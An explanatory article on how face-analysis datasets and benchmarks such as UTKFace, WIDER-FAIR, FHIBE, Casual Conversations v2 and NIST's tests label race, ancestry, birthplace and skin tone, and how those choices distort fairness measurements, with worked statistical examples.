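If one "other" class covers all four, a tester who finds many errors in it can't tell whether the software fails on Native American people or on blurred pictures. Some researchers at least separate the doubtful images. When Maluleke and colleagues had people relabel faces as Black, white or neither, they added a "Cannot Determine" option. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), which used language models to label faces, has a separate code for features that are hidden or unclear. But its only races are Asian, Black and "Others", so "Others" includes White people too. An "other" class can include anyone the dataset's creators chose not to name, even if that is most of the people in the dataset.

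### Who is in UTKFace's "Others"

AICIP, the University of Tennessee laboratory that released UTKFace, defines the dataset's catch-all class as "Others (like Hispanic, Latino, Middle Eastern)". These groups are only examples, so the class may also include Pacific Islanders, Native Americans and mixed-race people, but the documentation doesn't mention them.

AICIP states that the DEX algorithm estimated the age, gender and race labels and that one human annotator checked them. DEX is best known for estimating age, and AICIP does not explain how DEX identified a Latino or Middle Eastern face. The paper that AICIP lists with the dataset, *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (2017), does not explain this either. It describes a smaller set of 10,670 faces labeled for age and gender but not race.

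The class is the smallest of the five. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) counts 1,692 images in it, about 7% of the total, compared with 10,078 White, 4,526 Black, 3,975 Indian and 3,434 Asian images.

A broad residual class can also win a vote that each group within it would lose separately. In the invented vote on Nadia's photograph, 40% of workers would call her Indian, 30% Latina and 20% Middle Eastern. With UTKFace's list, the Latina and Middle Eastern votes would both count as "Others", which would beat Indian by 50% to 40%.

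Later researchers have treated these 1,692 faces in at least four ways. Teru and Chakraborty (2019), in *Towards Reducing Bias in Gender Classification*, kept them as a fifth group. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) removed the group because its "assorted ethnicities" have fewer features in common, another dataset in the study had no such class, and removing it would shorten training. Removing 7% of the images can't have saved much time, but the other two reasons make sense for a classifier that has to learn what each group looks like. They are weaker reasons for leaving these people out of a fairness test. The study's totals suggest that it kept the images for training on gender and age.

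Two other studies merged the class with opposite groups. *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis* (2019) combined "Others" with White as "Caucasian", and discarded the Indian faces because the dataset it was matching had no Indian category. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) divided UTKFace into "white" and "non-white". The same photograph of a Mexican man could therefore count as Caucasian in one study and non-white in the other.

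*Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani, 2020) describes UTKFace as having four race groups and doesn't mention its "Others" class.

### Why its error rate is hard to interpret

Teru and Chakraborty tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Their baseline model was right for 88.6% of the 474 test faces in UTKFace's "Others" category and for 89.5% of faces overall. The figure for "Others" is an average over an unknown mixture of people, so accuracy could be much lower for some groups within it.

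In the invented example below, the same software is tested on two datasets, and its error rate for each group never changes.

| Group within "Others" | Error rate | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 5% | 6 errors in 120 faces | 8 errors in 160 faces |
| Middle Eastern | 10% | 6 errors in 60 faces | 3 errors in 30 faces |
| Pacific Islander | 40% | 8 errors in 20 faces | 4 errors in 10 faces |
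| All "Others" | | 20 errors in 200 faces (10%) | 15 errors in 200 faces (7.5%) |

A developer who moved from dataset A to dataset B would appear to have cut errors by a quarter without improving anything.

A merged class can also distort comparisons within it. In the FairFace training images that Krishnan and colleagues used, women are half of the Latino faces but 31% of the Middle Eastern ones. If a tester merged the two groups, about 70% of the women would be Latino, compared with 51% of the men. A difference in accuracy between men and women could come partly from this difference in ethnic mix. Krishnan and colleagues kept the groups separate and found that accuracy among men was highest for Middle Eastern men, and accuracy among women was highest for Latino women.

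### What WIDER-FAIR removed

WIDER-FAIR is a dataset for testing face detection, the task of finding the faces in a picture. Its images come from *WIDER FACE*, a collection of 32,203 photographs of parades, concerts, sports matches and other events. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) marked 393,703 faces in the collection, about 12 per photograph, and half of the faces are only 10 to 50 pixels high.

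The creators of *WIDER-FAIR* removed photographs in two stages:

1. They removed every photograph with at least one face that was extremely blurred, almost hidden or smaller than 0.15% of the image. In a picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels, that is about 34 by 34 pixels.
2. One annotator labelled the remaining faces Asian, Black, Indian or White. The annotator could also choose "Other" for a group outside the list, such as Native American, or "Undetermined" if the picture was poor or the ethnicity unclear. If a photograph contained even one face without a usable label, the creators removed the whole photograph.

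The finished dataset no longer has an "Other" category, and every face in it belongs to one of the four named groups. "Undetermined" covers both poor images and ambiguous faces, so even a count of these labels would not show how many faces were ambiguous. There was only one annotator, so no disagreements could arise, but another annotator might have been sure about different faces.

The paper gives the dataset's size as 16,256 images, but this is almost certainly the number of faces. The counts by ethnicity and sex add up to exactly 16,256, although many of the photographs show several people. WIDER FACE's public files also mark faces in only 16,106 photographs, according to *SFA* (2018), a paper on detecting small faces. They mark 198,485 faces in total, so WIDER-FAIR kept about 8% of them. The first stage probably removed most of the rest, but the WIDER-FAIR paper doesn't report how many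 faces each stage removed.

### How removal changes the test

Removing whole photographs mainly affects group scenes. Suppose that each face has a 5% chance of being undetermined, independently of the others. A photograph with k faces then survives with probability 0.95 to the power k:

| Faces in the photograph | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 12 | 54% |
| 50 | 8% |

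Faces in the same picture share the same light and camera, so doubtful ones probably cluster in the same pictures, and more crowd pictures would remain than the table shows. Even so, a detector tested on the remaining pictures would encounter fewer crowds than it would at a real concert.

The rule also removes people who are easy to label. If an annotator can't choose a category for a man with a Black mother and a White father, the rule removes the whole family portrait, including his parents' faces. A dataset built this way may contain fewer mixed families than the original collection.

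The faces that remain after a dataset drops the doubtful ones are easier to label and may also be easier to detect. Suppose that software misses 5% of clear faces and 20% of doubtful ones, and that doubtful faces make up 10% of one group and 30% of another. Its error rates for the two groups are 6.5% and 9.5%. Without the doubtful faces, both rates are 5% and the gap disappears.

Whether removing blurred pictures is a mistake depends on the question being studied. The concern in WIDER-FAIR was that one group might have more blurred pictures than another, and that the effect of blur could then be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity. Removing the blurred pictures helps to isolate the effect of ethnicity. But estimating how often a security camera will miss people requires the blurred pictures, especially if some groups appear in more of them.

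The cleaning also makes the labels look more reliable. To check them, *WIDER-FAIR* had software predict each face's ethnicity from similar faces, using only the least blurred and least hidden ones. Most predictions matched the annotator's labels, which is good evidence that the annotator labeled clear faces consistently. The check provides little evidence about ambiguous faces, because the annotator had already been free to exclude them.

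WIDER-FAIR leaves out whole photographs so that every face in its training and test images has a label. But a detector learns from the positions of faces, which WIDER FACE already supplies, so WIDER-FAIR could have kept the doubtful faces in the overall results and left them out of the results by ethnicity. Amazon did something similar when it added age, gender and skin-tone labels to WIDER FACE. It labelled about 12,000 faces in 3,200 validation photographs, less than a third of the faces marked in the validation set.

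One good argument for the stricter rule is that WIDER-FAIR's creators also trained detectors with one ethnic group left out, and unlabelled faces could have let members of that group back in. The detector trained without Black faces found 83.5% of the Black faces in the test, compared with 85.7% for the detector trained without Asian faces and 86.5% for the one trained without Indian faces. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did no comparable harm to detection of the excluded group. The effect of excluding a group is therefore hard to predict, and nobody can use WIDER-FAIR to measure it for Native Americans, because they are missing from the test as well.

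### Small groups

Splitting "other" into named groups leaves fewer faces in each. If software makes three errors on 30 Pacific Islander faces, the observed error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of faces, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three errors in 30 faces, this comes to

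(0.100 + 0.064 ± 0.125) ÷ 1.128 = about 3% to 26%

With 300 errors in 3,000 faces, the observed rate is still 10%, but the interval narrows to about 9% to 11%. With no errors in 30 faces, the interval runs from zero to about 11%, so a perfect score on a small group is weak evidence that the software works well for that group. These figures assume the faces are independent, which photographs from a single event are not.

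Teru and Chakraborty's test had an 11.4% error rate on the 474 "Others" faces, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. If the class were made up of three equal groups with the same error rate, the interval for each would be about 7% to 17%. Testing more faces would narrow the interval for the whole class but wouldn't show which groups were in it.

Wei and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested software that rates facial attractiveness. It was wrong for 25% of Indian faces, 19% of Latino faces and 10% of White faces. None of the differences between racial groups was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The test may have been too small to confirm a real gap, so this result doesn't show that the software works equally well for everyone.

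Researchers often drop small groups. FairFace's creators dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans, and the practice extends beyond photographs. *To which reference class do you belong?* (2024), a study of brain scans, left out Native American participants in one of its sources because there were too few. It also left out everyone of mixed race. These people had reported their own race, so they were not excluded because annotators were unsure.

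Thirty faces are too few to measure a modest error rate, but they can reveal a very high one. Fifteen errors in 30 give an interval of about 33% to 67%, which is alarming if the rate for everyone else is 10%. Publishing the count and the interval warns readers of a problem they would not see if the tester dropped the group. A tester needs nearly 400 faces from the group to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points.

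### Counting people who choose several categories

Letting a face have several labels removes one of the reasons for a residual class. *Deep Architectures for Face Attributes* (2016) trained a classifier that could assign a celebrity to several ethnic groups, and the classifier left only 0.44% of the people tested without a group. People can also choose their own labels, as in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), whose supplement lists regions of ancestry from which participants could select more than one.

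The tester then has to decide where to count someone who chose two. Suppose that five people take part in a test:

| Person | Categories chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | White | Correct |
| Ben | Black | Correct |
| Chloe | Black and White | Error |
| David | Asian and White | Correct |
| Emi | Asian | Error |

The tester could count Chloe and David in every group they chose, put them in one combined group, or count each as half a person in each of two groups.

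| Group | In every chosen group | In one combined group | In fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 error in 3 (33%) | 0 in 1 (0%) | 0.5 in 2 (25%) |
| Black | 1 in 2 (50%) | 0 in 1 (0%) | 0.5 in 1.5 (33%) |
| Asian | 1 in 2 (50%) | 1 in 1 (100%) | 1 in 1.5 (67%) |
| More than one | – | 1 in 2 (50%) | – |

The same five results give an error rate for Asian people of 50%, 100% or 67%, depending on how people who chose several categories are counted. Five people are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the counting method also matters in a large dataset if many people choose several categories.

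Counting people in every group they chose shows how well the software works for everyone who identifies as Asian. However, the group sizes then add up to seven, and Chloe's error counts against both the Black and the White group. A tester who compares those two groups has to allow for the overlap, because ordinary statistical tests assume that the groups share no members.

One combined group counts everybody once, but it is another residual class, with the same weakness as UTKFace's "Others".

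Fractions also keep the total at five, which is useful for describing a dataset's make-up. But the equal split is only a convention, since Chloe never said she was half Black and half White. If a dataset's creator publishes all of each person's answers, where privacy allows, a tester can calculate all three versions and check whether the error gap depends on the method.

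## Recording self-reported ancestry or place of birth

An annotator who can't tell a person's ethnicity from a face has to guess or leave the person out, but most people know something about their own ancestry. Sony AI asked the people photographed for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset for testing software, about theirs. Meta asked the people in its Casual Conversations v2 videos for many personal details but chose not to ask about race. NIST's test photographs come from government files, so it can't question the people in them and instead groups them by their recorded country of birth.

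### Why Meta did not ask about race

*The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, Vietnam and the United States. Meta paid the participants, but the paper doesn't give the rate. Participants agreed that researchers could use the videos to assess the fairness of AI models. They could skip any personal question and can withdraw their data at any time. On camera, they read a passage from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* and answered one of five questions, such as how they usually spend their weekends.

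Participants gave their age, gender, languages, disabilities, location, and physical details such as eye colour and hair type. Some questions allowed several answers. A sample record lists one native language, five secondary languages, and a yes or no for each kind of disability. Trained annotators judged skin tone and voice pitch.

*Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022), which set out the dataset's design, explains why the dataset omits race and ethnicity. Countries define them differently, and the paper cites Roth's argument that no single dimension is a person's "true" race. Hazirbas and colleagues also argue that visible attributes are a more accurate basis for testing software that works from images. They thought location, skin tone and language would be enough for a basic analysis, so the benefit of asking about race did not justify collecting such sensitive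 information.

The differences between countries are a good reason not to use one list for all seven. But Meta could have asked each participant a question designed for their country, with Brazilians choosing among the five census colours and Americans among the US categories. Testers couldn't have combined the answers across countries, but they could have checked whether software failed more often for *preta* Brazilians than for *branca* ones.

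The substitutes can also fail to show ancestry. "Location" means the place where someone recorded the video, which Hazirbas and colleagues wanted mainly for studying dialects. A woman from Chennai who recorded a video in New Jersey counts under the United States. Her native language, Tamil, would suggest that her family came from southern India, which is more specific than FairFace's "Indian" label. Native language helps little in Brazil, where most people of every colour grow up speaking Portuguese. Skin tone separates some of the groups that language does not, but it may not distinguish a Korean American who grew up speaking English from a White neighbour.

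Comparisons between the seven countries need care too. The median participant was 25 in India and 34 in the United States, and the Indian group had a much higher ratio of men to women. A difference in error rates between the two countries could come from age or gender. None of the videos comes from Africa, Europe or the Middle East, so the dataset includes people from those regions only if they had moved to one of the seven countries.

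### How Sony asked about ancestry

FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* reports that they came from more than 80 countries and areas. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the 2025 *Nature* paper on FHIBE, lists the ancestry options. Participants had to choose at least one region, could add sub-regions, and could select as many of each as applied.

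| Region | Sub-regions |
|---|---|
| Africa | Northern, Eastern, Middle, Southern, Western |
| Americas | Caribbean, Central America, South America, Northern America |
| Asia | Central, Eastern, South-eastern, Southern, Western |
| Europe | Eastern, Northern, Southern, Western |
| Oceania | Australia and New Zealand, Melanesia, Micronesia, Polynesia |

On this form, people give their ancestry as one or more parts of the world, with no mention of race or colour. Nationality is a separate question that also allows several answers. Nadia, the invented woman from São Paulo with four Lebanese grandparents, could answer Western Asia for ancestry and Brazilian for nationality. Daniel, who has a Black mother and a White father, could choose Africa and Europe. The form needs no "mixed" box, and his answer doesn't depend on whether he looks mixed to anyone. Strangers seldom labelled the people in the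 Chicago Face Database's multiracial expansion as mixed-race, but a form like Sony's could have recorded the mixed ancestry of all of them.

The options don't specify how far back to trace ancestry. An African American whose ancestors have lived in Virginia for three centuries could reasonably choose Western Africa, Northern America or both. A White Australian could choose Europe or Oceania. "Americas" may therefore include Indigenous people, descendants of enslaved Africans and descendants of European settlers, and a tester can't separate them by region alone.

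The five regions are also broad. Lebanese, Indian, Vietnamese and Japanese people all belong under Asia, although FairFace would put them in four different groups. Egyptians and Nigerians both belong under Africa. The sub-regions solve much of this problem, but only for people who chose to give one. A tester who wanted a Middle Eastern and North African group, for example, would have to combine Western Asia with Northern Africa and leave out anyone who answered only "Asia" or "Africa".

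According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, quality-control workers could add their own answer if they disagreed with a participant about visible features such as hair colour or apparent skin tone, but for ancestry they could look only for systematic errors. That is the right policy, since nobody can verify a person's self-reported ancestry or place of birth from a photograph.

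People may have reasons to give incomplete or false answers. Sony told participants that their pictures and personal details would be public, and Hutiri and Hoag list the freedom to choose acceptable categories as a protection. Someone who feared discrimination could therefore leave out part of their ancestry. The companies that recruited for Sony also had diversity targets, which might have tempted a few people to claim an ancestry that was in demand, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

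Participants also supplied facts that no annotator could have seen, such as whether two people in the dataset were biologically related. This matters for face recognition because software is more likely to confuse siblings than strangers. Sony also used the participants' answers to check its recruitment. It had aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but found that people of African and Asian ancestry were over-represented.

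Eligibility rules limit whom FHIBE represents. Participants had to be adults and answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions in an English test. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, and four US states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington). People of Chinese ancestry in FHIBE are therefore English speakers living outside mainland China, so a developer selling software in mainland China would need other data as well.

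### NIST's country-of-birth groups

NIST tests face recognition with photographs from visa applications, border crossings and similar government records, which usually include a person's country of birth but not their race. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, used photographs of people from 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. They thought birthplace could be a "reasonable proxy for race" in those countries, and a useful category in its own right for software used at borders.

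NIST's December 2025 guide to its tests of one-to-many search, in which software looks for one face among many, describes four groups:

| Birth region | Countries include | Women in the searched database | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | Poland, Russia, Ukraine | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal | 10,675 | 12,163 |
| East Asia | China, Japan, Korea | 94,115 | 61,147 |
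| South Asia | India, Pakistan, Myanmar | 63,412 | 64,094 |

NIST searches this database for people who aren't in it and counts how often the software returns a match anyway. In one example from the guide, this happens about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and in another, about 19 times as often for West African women. In a third example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are not inevitable.

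These ratios partly reflect the make-up of the database, as NIST warns. A woman born in Japan can be confused with any of 94,115 East Asian women, while a woman born in Poland has only 27,994 Eastern European women to be confused with. If false matches occur almost entirely within a group, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ ≈ N × f

Here f is the chance that the software wrongly matches one pair, N is the number of people in the group, and the approximation holds when N × f is small. Dividing each ratio by the relative size of the group gives the difference per pair:

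East Asian women: 200 ÷ (94,115 ÷ 27,994) = about 60

West African women: 19 ÷ (10,675 ÷ 27,994) = about 50

The difference per pair is therefore much smaller for East Asian women and much larger for West African women. Both figures are rough because some people have several photographs in the database and some software doesn't compare every pair. They show why a ratio from one database can't be used to predict results in another.

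NIST avoids this problem in its one-to-one tests, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. *FRTE Demographics* compares pairs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 such comparisons produce a false match overall, then measures the false match rate in each group. The test covers five regions, each with ten groups (two sexes and five age bands). To compare a region with Eastern Europe, NIST divides one region's geometric mean false match rate by the other's.

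A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, which limits the effect of one extreme value. Rates of 1, 1 and 100 per million have an ordinary average of 34 but a geometric mean of about 4.6. The regional ratio can therefore look moderate even if the software is very unreliable for, say, older women. NIST also publishes the worst rate for any group, which reveals such problems better. Singal reported results in September 2026 that still had differences between groups.

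Birthplace data can show differences that a broad label assigned by an observer would hide. Grother and colleagues found the highest false-positive rates among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. This result was visible because the test separated East Asia from South Asia instead of averaging them as "Asian".

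### Birthplace in diverse countries

The same 2019 report also shows that grouping people by birthplace can hide differences between races. Its US police photographs were labeled with race instead of country of birth, and the highest false-positive rates were for American Indians. Most of these people were presumably born in the United States, as were most of the White and Black people in the same files, so NIST could not have found this result if it had grouped the photographs by birthplace.

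Singapore makes the problem easy to calculate, because its census publishes each group's share of residents. The error rates below are invented.

| Group | Share of residents | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 74.3% | 2% |
| Malay | 13.5% | 4% |
| Indian | 9.0% | 12% |
| Others | 3.2% | 4% |

The overall error rate for Singapore would be about 3.2%, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone that the software fails almost four times as often for Indian Singaporeans.

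Testing random pairs of people from a diverse country can also understate the risk of false matches, because many of the pairs are easy to tell apart. Two Singapore residents chosen at random have only a 58% chance of belonging to the same group, which is the sum of the squared group shares. If the software confused people only within a group, at a rate of 10 in 100,000 pairs, a test of random Singaporean pairs would find a rate of about 6 in 100,000.

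NIST's choice of countries reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. NIST notes in its guide that about 30% of Nigerians are Hausa, 15.5% Yoruba and 15.2% Igbo, and that it has no such detail about the people in its photographs. Its South Asian group covers countries from Afghanistan to Myanmar, and people across that region vary a great deal in appearance. Grouping by birthplace also puts some people in the wrong group, such as a woman born in Lagos to Indian parents, though a few such cases will barely affect an average over thousands of people.

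### Choosing between self-reports and appearance

Each source would preserve a different part of Nadia's background.

| Source | What it would record | What a tester would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | One label chosen by strangers, perhaps Indian | Her ancestry and nationality |
| Casual Conversations v2 | United States, Portuguese as native language, apparent skin tone | That her grandparents were Lebanese |
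| FHIBE | Western Asian ancestry, Brazilian nationality | Which race strangers think she is |
| NIST | Born in Brazil, so not in the test | How the software performs for her |

The main argument for self-report is that people know more about their families than annotators do. They can give several answers, and nobody overrules them because they look unusual for their group. Self-reported data can therefore show how well software works for people of Lebanese ancestry, for example, including those whom annotators would have labelled Indian or White.

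Self-reports are less useful for studying discrimination based on appearance, because that requires labels for how other people perceive a person's race. FHIBE doesn't include strangers' judgements of race, but a dataset could include both these and self-reports, as the psychologists' portrait databases do.

Grouping errors by self-reported ancestry can also understate a problem caused by the camera. NIST explains that failures to match two photographs of the same person depend heavily on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. Suppose software fails on 10% of dark-skinned people and 2% of everyone else. If 75% of the people who report African ancestry and 25% of those who report Asian ancestry have dark skin, the error rates for the two ancestry groups are 8% and 4%. That gap of four percentage points is half the gap between dark-skinned people and everyone else.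 FHIBE also records apparent skin tone, lighting and camera type, so a tester can compare people photographed under similar conditions.

According to NIST, false matches between different people occur even in pictures of excellent quality, mainly because faces are anatomically similar. Ancestry and birthplace are more useful for studying these errors, because relatives and people from the same region tend to share facial features that a skin-tone label doesn't capture.

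### Cost, scale and privacy

Collecting FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, and quality control, legal services and the data platform cost about another $450,000. Neither figure includes the work of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. Collection alone cost about $30 per photograph, or $156 per person. At $30 each, collecting as many images as FairFace contains (108,501) would cost more than $3 million. Once people have agreed to take part, asking about their ancestry should add little to these costs.

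Sony required its contractors to pay participants at least the minimum wage in their country of residence and to state the rates in advance. This is a clearer commitment than Meta's description of its participants as "paid". Minimum wages vary widely, however, so people in different countries could receive very different amounts for similar photographs.

The cost keeps these datasets small. FHIBE's 1,981 people would average about 40 in each of Sony's 50 target groups. If software failed for four people in a group of 40, the observed error rate would be 10%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 23%. Taking more photographs of the same 40 people would not narrow that interval much. NIST searches with photographs of 654,431 people, so it can measure rare errors that would probably not appear in tests on FHIBE.

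Data collected with consent can still harm the people in it. FHIBE links each person's face to their ancestry, nationality, age and pronouns, and Hutiri and Hoag state that Sony can't guarantee anonymity. The consent process included a warning about misuse such as deepfakes. Sony publishes some details, including disability and country of residence, only as totals. It also removed exact locations and obscured bystanders who had not agreed to appear.

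Participants can ask Sony to delete their data, and Sony commits to responding within 30 days. It then publishes a new version and emails users telling them to destroy the old one. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) gives an email address for removal requests. These arrangements give people much more control than they would have over a photograph in FairFace, where they might never find out how they were labelled. But Sony acknowledges in its consent form that withdrawal can't undo research or software already based on someone's data, and neither company can be sure that every user deletes old copies.

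Sony tries to limit misuse through its licence, which prohibits users from predicting participants' race or ethnicity and from evaluating tools that sort people into biometric categories. The rule protects participants, but it also prevents researchers from using FHIBE to measure how often an ethnicity classifier such as FairFace's disagrees with people's self-reported ancestry. They also can't use it to evaluate face recognition tools for law enforcement, where a false match could lead to an arrest.

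## Replacing categories with skin tone, similarity or continuous scores

Asking people about their ancestry produces better-informed categories, but it still sorts them into groups. Some researchers want to replace categories with measurements of skin tone, judgements of how similar faces look, or continuous scores that can place a face between groups.

### The dispute over keeping categories

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe a dilemma for people who build software that affects access to jobs, loans or housing. Software that ignores race reproduces the inequality of the society it learns from, but using racial categories, even to correct that inequality, treats them as facts about individuals and so helps to entrench them. Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle in which people assign one another to races, the races live and work apart, their opportunities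 differ, and the unequal results make the categories seem real.

Their solution is to look for segregation directly. They start with the dissimilarity index, a common measure of how far apart two groups live:

D = ½ × the sum over all neighbourhoods of |w ÷ W − b ÷ B|

Here w and b are the numbers of White and Black residents in a neighbourhood, and W and B are the totals for the city. If 80% of White residents and 20% of Black residents live in the north, and everyone else lives in the south, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. Benthall and Haynes would replace the racial labels with data on appearance, class and national origin, and use software to find which of these traits neighbourhoods are segregated by. Developers could then check whether a system treats the resulting groups fairly.

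Hanna and colleagues agree that researchers use racial statistics too uncritically, but they call replacing race with inferred groups "a grave error". Society created race, but race still affects how people are treated. Groups inferred from housing may also be of little use for studying policing, schools or employment. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers of DNA-testing companies do with genetic ancestry.

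For face datasets, Hanna and colleagues have the stronger case, because testing for discrimination by appearance requires perceived labels. Benthall and Haynes's segregation method also requires addresses, which Flickr photographs don't come with. But they also recommend recording who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances, which would suit face datasets well.

### Skin type and facial measurements

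The best-known substitute for race in face datasets is skin type. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used it to test how well three commercial services could tell women from men. Its dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, has photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and the researchers called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. The highest error rate for any service was 34.7% on darker-skinned women and 0.8% on lighter-skinned men.

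The paper *Gender Shades* gives three reasons for using skin type instead of race. People in one racial category can have very different skin, so a benchmark of light-skinned Black Americans would not show how software performs for dark-skinned ones. Racial categories also vary between countries and over time. Finally, default camera settings suit lighter skin, so skin type is directly connected to one likely cause of errors. The project's question-and-answer page at the MIT Media Lab, however, calls skin type "a limited proxy for ethnicity".

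In this benchmark, skin type is closely tied to continent. About 97% of the darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments and about 87% of the lighter-skinned people in Nordic ones. Differences in face shape, or in how each parliament takes its portraits, could contribute to the gap. South Africa allows a better comparison, because its parliament supplied about 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the project has stopped distributing the benchmark because the GDPR now protects many of the photographs.

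Merler, Ratha and colleagues at IBM (2019) thought that skin colour, age and gender were not enough to describe how faces differ. In *Diversity in Faces*, they applied ten sets of measurements to about 970,000 faces from the Flickr collection that FairFace also used. The measurements include distances between points on the face, symmetry, and skin colour. They preferred continuous values to labels and wanted measurements that people could interpret.

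Facial measurements give a much fuller description of a face, but a tester can't tell from them which differences matter. Hanna and colleagues also warn that grouping people by facial landmarks recalls physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces, which helped to promote scientific racism. Measurements can still be used to sort people by ethnicity. Researchers built a dataset of Tibetan, Korean and Uyghur faces and used distances between landmarks to tell the three groups apart.

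### From six skin types to ten shades

The Fitzpatrick scale is an odd choice for photographs because Fitzpatrick designed it to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, using a person's history of sunburn and the colour of their skin, hair and eyes. It began with four types, and he added the two darkest later. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that three of the six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves few for everyone else.

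Ellis Monk of Harvard University created a ten-shade scale to cover a wider range. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023), which Monk co-wrote, tested the scale on 1,515 photographs of 19 people. Five trained annotators in each of five countries (Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines) chose a shade for every photograph. Their median answer was within one shade of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people. Random guesses would be that close about 28% of the time if the people were spread evenly over the scale, so the annotators did far better than chance.

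Skin tone ratings varied with where the annotators lived. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly gave one person shades 3 to 5, while those in the United States gave the same person shades 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, unless the lighting is good. Skin tone labels are thus still subjective, and following this recommendation takes many more judgements. Schumann and colleagues also had annotators label 86,809 faces from ordinary web photographs. Ten judgements for each of those faces would come to about 868,000, compared with 260,000 for the usual three.

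### FairFace's objections to skin colour

*FairFace* gives three reasons for not using skin colour as a stand-in for race: lighting changes it, it varies greatly within each group, and it is a single dimension while race has many.

The lighting problem is serious for software that computes skin colour from pixels. A common measure is the Individual Typology Angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b) × 180 ÷ π

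In the individual typology angle, L is the lightness of the skin from 0 to 100, b is how yellow it is, and a higher angle means lighter skin. If L is 65 and b is 15, the angle is 45 degrees. If a shadow lowers L to 55 and leaves b unchanged, the angle falls to about 18 degrees, and the person moves from "light" to "tan" under the usual cut-offs. Poor light affects trained people's ratings much less. In tests by Schumann and colleagues, their median answer was on average 0.78 of a shade from Monk's in both good and poor light.

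Variation in skin colour within racial groups is a problem only when skin colour is used to infer race. Buolamwini and Gebru cite the same variation as a reason to label skin colour directly. If software fails on dark skin, a single error rate for Black people hides the failure when most of the Black people in the test have lighter skin.

The strongest objection is that skin tone is only one dimension of how faces differ. Kärkkäinen and Joo measured skin tone by individual typology angle for every group in FairFace and found that it could not separate some groups, including East Asian and White faces. Yet in one of NIST's examples, false matches were far more common for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. A test that sorted faces only into lighter and darker would probably have put most of these women in the same group and missed the difference.

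*FairFace* uses race labels and adds measured skin colour as a supplement. That is a sensible combination, because the two labels reveal different errors.

### Comparing faces without naming groups

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, tried to describe faces without giving annotators a list of groups. They showed annotators three faces at a time and asked them to pick the one least like the other two, ignoring pose, expression, lighting and accessories. The 1,645 annotators made 638,180 such judgements about 4,921 faces. The judgements covered 0.003% of the possible sets of three, so the researchers trained a model to predict the rest.

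The model gives each face a list of numbers. To calculate how similar two faces are, it multiplies their numbers position by position and adds up the results. Suppose that there are only two positions:

| Face | Numbers |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 |
| B | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 |

The similarity of A and B is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. For A and C it is 1, and for B and C it is 0. A face is likely to be the odd one out if the other two are similar, so the predicted chance that people pick C is

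e² ÷ (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 11.11 = about 67%

The chance is about 24% for B and 9% for A. During training, the model adjusts the numbers so that its predictions fit the judgements as closely as possible. The model started with 128 positions for each face, but only 22 turned out to matter.

The model correctly predicted 61.9% of the judgements held back from training, compared with 33% for guessing. It had little room to improve because people often disagree. On a separate set of 1,000 triplets, always choosing the most popular answer would have been right 65.5% of the time.

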